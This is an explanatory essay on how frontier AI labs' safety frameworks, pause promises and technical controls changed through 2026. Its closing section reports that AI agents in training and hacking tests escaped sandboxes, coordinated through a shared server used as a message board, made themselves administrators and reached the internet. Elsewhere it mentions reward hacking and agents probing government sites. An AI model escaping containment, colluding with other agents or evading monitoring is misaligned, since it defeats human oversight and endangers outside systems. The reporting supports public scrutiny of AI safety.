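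OpenAI announced its strongest rules for internal use recently and outside its framework. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it mainly monitored internal coding agents and the largest training runs, leaving some training and other work with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage, with sandboxes to contain models during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use them. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI would not have to amend its framework to drop a practice it has described only in a blog post.

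Anthropic's amendments show how much a framework can change in a few months. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board, the power to request an outside review of a risk report. In July it reduced the group of employees to whom it must show unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 people. Other cleared staff still get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic records each change in a public log, so outsiders can at least see when a commitment has changed.

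The other two published frameworks, from Meta and xAI, are weaker. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a fuller account of how dangers might arise and with provisions on loss of control, but recommends measurable thresholds and a way to audit Meta's compliance. It describes "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including the absence of data on AI research ability. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework by June 2026.

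### "Will", "aim to" and "may"

Much of the language in these documents sounds like a promise but isn't one. Anthropic is fairly open about this. Its table of thresholds separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" when describing the recommendations. It argues that if one careful company held back, the least careful would set the pace of development.

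The two columns differ considerably in places. One threshold concerns models that could substitute for the few hundred world-leading specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the industry-wide recommendation is security roughly at level 4 of a five-level scale by RAND, an American research organisation. That level should stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hackers, including those who work for states. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Its present protections, called ASL-3, include filters on requests and answers, vetted access for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways round the filters.

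Most of what Anthropic says it "will" do concerns publication and procedure. It will publish a risk report every three to six months and pay an outside party about once a year to review whether it followed its own procedures. It also makes a commitment about safety, that it "will maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment and other safeguards, are "not hard commitments". Anthropic "will work toward a practice" of seeking outside review of its risk reports, but such a review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need.

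Anthropic's policy commits the company to notifying its board of certain breaches but leaves notifying the public optional. If an employee reports a breach, and Anthropic confirms it and finds a material risk to safety, the company "will" notify the board and "may" notify the public.

Some firm promises also leave a laboratory room to change its practice. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits to either keep following the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. Readers can therefore expect to learn eventually if a safeguard has weakened, but they have no guarantee that it will stay in place.

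OpenAI's description of its new monitoring system also mixes requirements with weaker commitments. The company requires monitoring for certain work, "aims" to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and expects staff to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This is weaker than an automatic shutdown, but it does set a time limit.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog AI Lab Watch preferred the 2025 version to the original, partly because the new version dealt prominently with misalignment during internal deployment. The blog still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally does not say how confident it must be that a safeguard works. The same complaint applies to the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends every developer make. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea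 of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

### A model that can automate AI research

All three leading frameworks have a threshold for AI that can do AI research. This threshold matters more than most because a company that automates its own research could reach every other threshold sooner, and its staff might understand less about how the next model was developed.

Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, or Anthropic expected it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation.

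Anthropic defines "doubled" progress as two years of progress at the earlier rate made in one year. If developers normally triple their computing power in a year and also make their methods three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold, so doubled progress would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

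In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much of it depends on AI. This can have odd results if the easy discoveries run out. For example, the annual gain might fall from ninefold to threefold without AI tools but stay at ninefold with them. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold gains make ninefold. The laboratory would depend heavily on AI researchers, but the threshold would not be met because overall progress had stayed steady.

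Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement rather than a steady trend. That is reasonable, but a model that does much of a laboratory's research could sabotage that research whatever the pace of progress. Anthropic handles that danger under its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where it plans to report on its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk.

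Until early 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It nevertheless published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

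Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced its rewritten policy, which it said would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The current text has no entry-level threshold. Whatever the reason for the change, Anthropic no longer has to determine whether its models meet that threshold, which it had found hard to do, and the threshold that replaced it is much further from being met. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more measurable thresholds.

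If a model reached the current threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It would also pursue unusually ambitious security projects, some of which it had already launched by April. It recommends stricter measures for the industry, which would probably require controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass.

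OpenAI sets its High threshold lower. A model reaches it when its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Reaching this threshold requires stronger security. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a research agent better than any human, or if it allows a new generation of model to be developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

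In September 2026 OpenAI reported, based on five tests, that Astra was below High capability. The most realistic test consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. It did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

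In another test, Astra had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. The score is the share of training time saved, and the best human solution saves 72.38%. Astra beat its predecessor, though OpenAI cautioned that the exercise is far too small to show that a model could design and carry out a frontier training run. The remaining tests involved writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, improving small open models within five hours, and solving 72 machine-learning competition problems.

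Five days after the system card appeared, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold defined as one good assistant for each researcher. The two don't necessarily contradict each other, because a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of an engineer's, and much of it may be work that nobody would have paid an engineer to do. Still, OpenAI defined the threshold by a model's effect on its researchers, then judged Astra by its performance on five sets of tasks. Figures on what agents contribute inside the company would be better evidence, and OpenAI evidently collects some.

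Astra was below High, so it triggered no extra safeguards in this category. OpenAI's staff use it under heavy monitoring, but largely because of its hacking ability. Under the framework as written, a future model that was better at research but worse at hacking could get fewer controls.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defines two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The second level calls for stronger protection against theft. At both levels, Google DeepMind extends its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use.

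The same model could therefore reach one company's threshold and not another's. A system that made every researcher moderately more productive could reach OpenAI's High threshold well before it could replace a whole team at Google DeepMind, and it would be further still from replacing Anthropic's entire research staff. Anthropic could rely on such a system for years without reaching its own policy's threshold, provided progress did not accelerate.

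### How outside graders rate the frameworks

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded the frameworks on how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and on how they govern that process. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI got a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

The lower grades are harder to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but finished just behind xAI, which has one. The institute attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment. It gives the same explanation for DeepSeek, which has the same regulators but failed, so something else must account for DeepSeek's lower grade. The grades also predate Anthropic's July revision and OpenAI's new monitoring rules.

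SaferAI, a French non-profit, compares frameworks with established risk management in other hazardous industries and scores them as percentages. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Those scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and are best read as judging an earlier generation of documents. SaferAI and the institute's reviewers agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but disagree about whether Google DeepMind or Meta comes next. SaferAI's scores look harsher because it compares the laboratories with industries that already manage catastrophic risk.

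### Are the thresholds too vague?

The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also set measurable thresholds. Anthropic replies that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. In 2024 it said the science of evaluation was not "mature enough" to determine how much margin to leave between a model and a threshold.

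OpenAI's experience with Astra gives that reply some support. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI compares the result with an expert score of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused to answer many of the questions, and counting each refusal as correct raises its score to 90%. Whether Astra scores above or below the experts therefore depends on how the testers treat refusals. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the more cautious choice.

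Astra scored zero on another biology test, which had a threshold of 30%. OpenAI is retiring that test, partly because some interim versions of the model inferred from a label in the test's software that each question had only one right answer. If OpenAI had written either test into its framework as the trigger, it would now be bound to a poor measure.

Numerical limits can also be too easy to meet. In August 2025 xAI adopted a limit for dishonesty under which it would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on a standard test. Anyone can check whether xAI has kept to that limit, but meeting it provides little reassurance.

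However, Anthropic could identify some minor failings only because its rules were precise. Its first policy required tests every three months and a sixfold safety margin. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the margin. It relaxed both requirements in the next version. The current policy sets exact deadlines for publishing reports but mostly leaves the level of danger to judgement.

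The companies put figures on the harm they fear. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic describes the weapons it worries about most as able to cause consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. But the frameworks set no limit on how likely such an event may be before the company has to act. Immature testing is a good reason to keep revising the tests, but it doesn't justify leaving out this limit, because a company can decide how much risk it will accept before it can measure the risk well. Stating a limit would at least oblige the company to publish a risk estimate that others could dispute.

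Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI covers only specific dangers that it has named and can measure, which leaves out any that nobody thought of. The events of July 2026 support his objection to some extent. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

A company could reduce the problem of weak tests for the dangers it has named by deciding in advance whether to tighten controls when results are inconclusive. OpenAI tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly required a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under the current version, by contrast, a model crosses the automated-research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has.

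## When would a laboratory have to stop?

A safety framework also needs to specify what a laboratory will do if a model is already dangerous and its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta made pause commitments for that case but have since weakened or dropped them. The Future of Life Institute found that some of these companies now make stopping depend on what their competitors do.

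### From the first promises to the present ones

Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what the company's models could do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out one narrow exception, which is that in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

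The other three companies followed over the next year and a half.

| Company | First promise | Later wording | Effect of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | July 2026: delay the most capable models in two defined scenarios | Their progress and safeguards decide whether either scenario applies |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no further development if risk after safeguards exceeds "high"; no release if it exceeds "medium" | April 2025: halt development of Critical models until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival has a comparable model with weaker ones |
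| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if tests raise an alert before safeguards are ready, put work on hold or add further checks | September 2025: no release without an adequate safety case | Google may lower security if public models are as capable and less secure |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | June 2026: weakened or void, by the Future of Life Institute's account | If a rival's model would do the same harm, Meta's is no longer unique |

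Some of these promises were weaker than they look. Google DeepMind could always add more precise tests instead of stopping. OpenAI's halt for Critical models lasts only until the company has written a standard for them, and nobody outside OpenAI has to approve it.

Anthropic's promise first mattered in May 2025, when the company was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not tell whether the model had passed the threshold for its third safety level, ASL-3. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on 22 May and released the model with them. Anthropic later said its staff had built better filters for these safeguards because of the policy, which suggests that a promise to stop can improve safety even if the laboratory never has to stop.

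Eight days before that release, however, Anthropic narrowed the security half of ASL-3 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from weapons came mainly from many users getting past the filters. This may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard shortly before it had to meet it.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger". Version 3.0 of the policy introduced the current split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. If the plans fall short of the recommendations, Anthropic has to describe the gap in its risk reports, but it no longer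 has a general duty to stop.

In its defence, Anthropic first admitted that its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the unclear evidence persuaded hardly anyone. Meanwhile, the federal government had begun to prioritise competitiveness and economic growth.

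Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic said that defining its higher safety levels to make compliance easy would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

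A company should withdraw a promise it expects to break, and Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy before it reached the higher levels. But the case for a pause is clearest when a threshold requires security that is impossible to achieve. If nobody can stop a hostile state from stealing a model that could do enormous harm, the original policy plainly required Anthropic not to train it yet.

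Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had argued publicly for if-then commitments in 2024, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" and committing to pause alone under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He wrote that they said this when he accused the company of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and that they urged him to hold Anthropic to this policy instead.

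In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any laboratory's safety promises. Anthropic had always been formally able to amend the policy with its board's approval, so anyone who treated the promise as binding was relying on the company to choose not to change it.

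A narrower duty to delay survives in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet the threshold for automated research, and it applies in two scenarios:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
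- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither scenario covers a close race in which at least one developer is careless or secretive, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes a clear lead unlikely, and a single rival that keeps its safeguards secret would rule out the other scenario. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances, as it was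 always free to do, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

### Competitor clauses and marginal risk

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models when judging risk. The six companies assessed marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline that includes what rivals have already released.

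OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support this claim. Anthropic's clause, in force from October 2024 until the February 2026 rewrite, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

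In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still said some safeguards are effective for society only if every relevant company provides similar protection.

The rationale for these clauses is that if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, a company that refuses to give it loses customers and protects nobody. Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is often sensible, but doubt that a company can reliably measure it against competitors. The company would have to know how capable the rival's model is, when laboratories struggle to work this out for their own models, as happened with Claude Opus 4. It would have to know which safeguards the rival uses, although some are secret and others leave no visible trace in a model's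 answers. It would also have a commercial reason to conclude that the rival was reckless.

Even with perfect information, the reasoning works only for some dangers. It applies to the terrorist only if he knows that the less guarded model exists, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. Accidents are different, because a model that encourages delusions or gives bad medical advice does more harm the more people use it, whatever other models do. The reasoning is even weaker for loss of control. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is just under 2%, so the second model adds nearly as much danger as the first.

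Williams and colleagues also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk add up without anyone noticing. Suppose AI already creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and five companies release new models one after another. Each model adds 0.2 percentage points, which its developer considers acceptable, and the next company then includes that added risk in its baseline.

| Release | Baseline | Added risk | Total afterwards | Increase over baseline |
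|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.2 points | 1.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.4% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 1.6% | 14% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 1.8% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 2.0% | 11% |

Total risk has doubled, although each company could truthfully say it added very little. The later releases look more responsible than the earlier ones, because the same increase is a smaller share of a larger baseline. If all five companies had measured against the original 1% and refused to go more than half a percentage point above it, the third release would have exceeded the limit.

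OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because rivals can keep weakening their safeguards and OpenAI only has to stay slightly ahead of them. Williams and colleagues suggest imagining an airline that asked a regulator for permission to cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A baseline with a fixed date would work better, and the companies already use such baselines elsewhere. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model's help with what would be possible if the best models were still those of 2023, and OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline for measuring automated research.

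### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic no longer needs a competitor clause, because it now bases its whole policy on the assumption that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

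In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are very large and that building AI safely is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not say what would change its mind.

RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose you think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if your company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But stopping might lead the others to slow down too. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%. Stopping would then be the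 better bet if the others were more than two-thirds likely to follow. Most of the disagreement is about that likelihood, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

A more awkward problem with the first two numbers is that every laboratory can believe it is the 80% company and its rivals are the 60% companies. If they all believe this, they all race, each thinking it is protecting the world from the others. The comparison also assumes that one company's model replaces another's, when in practice both companies build one. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a careful company that carries on adds another chance of disaster to those its rivals are already taking.

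Amodei partly concedes this, writing that Anthropic can influence the industry more if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." His case for leading is what he calls a Race to the Top, in which other companies copy good practices because recruits and customers reward them. He describes these effects as very strong. If they are strong enough to spread safety research and better disclosure, they might also spread restraint, so if one company stopped, others might soon stop too.

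The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause before negotiating. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. On this view, Amodei is right that a unilateral pause cannot solve the problem, but a pause could still help bring about an international slowdown.

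The argument against one company stopping alone is convincing against a long halt with no end date. It is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks, because a company with a lead of a few months would still be ahead afterwards. The argument also doesn't justify abandoning a promise before the feared situation arrives, and when Anthropic rewrote its policy, it acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen".

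### Stopping together

Laboratories may be reluctant to stop before their competitors do, and the obvious remedy is a joint pause. In mid-2026, the three leading laboratories voiced heavily conditional support for one, but this did not resolve the problem because none of them offered to stop first.

After a summer of incidents, the companies became a little more definite. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the companies had settled on the milder word "pacing", and that Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for it as soon as possible. The word "lawful" matters because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly could look like a restraint of trade.

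Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

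Similar public statements do not normally prove an agreement in an American court, so the subscribers may struggle to win their case. A lawsuit can still make company lawyers nervous about the private conversations that a joint pause would require. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

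Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement between companies to stop, but it does not explain why a company has not stopped on its own, since one company's decision is not an agreement. It also would not prevent Congress from imposing a slowdown.

### The pauses of 2026

Although OpenAI and Anthropic are reluctant to promise a pause, both held back some work in 2026, usually in response to an accident.

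On 18 August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

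By then OpenAI was also treating Astra as possibly Critical, so the pause had some basis in the company's framework as well as in the attack. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the announcement. In September it again stopped training its latest models, because its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

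Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July, involving models that it was deliberately testing without their normal protections against hacking. In one case, an outside tester had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Most of the suspended training had resumed by 1 September. Mills and Sabin note that Anthropic had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

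On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. This time, Amodei said, no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said that it would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

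Anthropic had also put limits on models that it had already trained. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had restricted its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay applies only to training, and the pause on releases has no end date, though some news reports did not distinguish between these measures.

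Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market open after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt much, though rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating that weekend. One of StanislavKrym's readers suspected that Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant trick.

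The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the median postponement is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research, so its staff and existing models can keep finding improvements for the next run. The estimate covers only lost time, and better protection against theft would be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

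Anthropic's other new measure, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step, and he wants a compulsory version lasting 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
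|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the rest come from Lifland. Both sources used the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland's 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps observing the wait while AI takes over AI development, when waiting would harm the company most. The wait has a modest effect because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two".

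The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. Häggström, who thinks the driver should stop the car, changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) after reading about the 14 days.

Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after his essay, the July version of the policy was still current. That version contains neither the 14-day wait nor the higher standard that led the company to delay training.

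## Do the technical controls work?

A laboratory that doesn't want to pause its work needs adequate safeguards. Several safeguards failed in the summer of 2026, and the companies and outside investigators have since published a lot about why.

### What the companies rely on

Most of the effort to control models goes into training. Developers reward a model for behaving as they intend, such as refusing to help with a weapon and sticking to its task. When training fails, the model learns to pursue something else, often just a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from ten years earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

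Filters are meant to stop people from misusing a model. They are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as someone trying to grow a pathogen or break into a network. A filter can block a harmful request even when the main model would have helped with it. It fails if someone disguises a request well enough, or if it isn't running, which is harder to notice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months before the company spotted it, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

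AI agents may take thousands of actions before a person looks, so other AI systems monitor them. These monitors read the agent's actions and any written reasoning, and alert staff to anything suspicious. Monitoring can prevent harm only if someone runs it on the right model and someone acts on the alerts.

Access restrictions don't depend on the model behaving well. The company runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and limits the networks, passwords and permissions it can use. These restrictions fail if the agent escapes. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI contractor, who calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure". She used to audit the kind of systems found in nuclear plants, where engineers often cut the physical connection to the internet.

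Weight security is meant to stop hackers, disloyal staff or the model itself from copying the weights. Theft is the worst failure of the technical controls because nobody can reverse it, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Outsiders know least about this control, partly because describing the defences in detail would help thieves.

### The Hugging Face incident

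ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the test to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it turns off its public products' protective filters and relies on the sandbox to contain the model. In July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of about the same size, which caused most of the damage and which OpenAI never intended to release.

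The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get out through a server that supplies approved software to the sandboxes, but it left a file behind. On 12 May an agent with a similar problem left a note on the server, asking any other agent that had its missing file to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that should have been working alone. By 26 May some of them had used the server to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about that time.

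On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test made themselves administrators of the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The activity continued until 4 July, when it crashed the server. OpenAI then took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating.

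By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later sent three people to OpenAI for six days to reconstruct what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in, though many probably never found the board.

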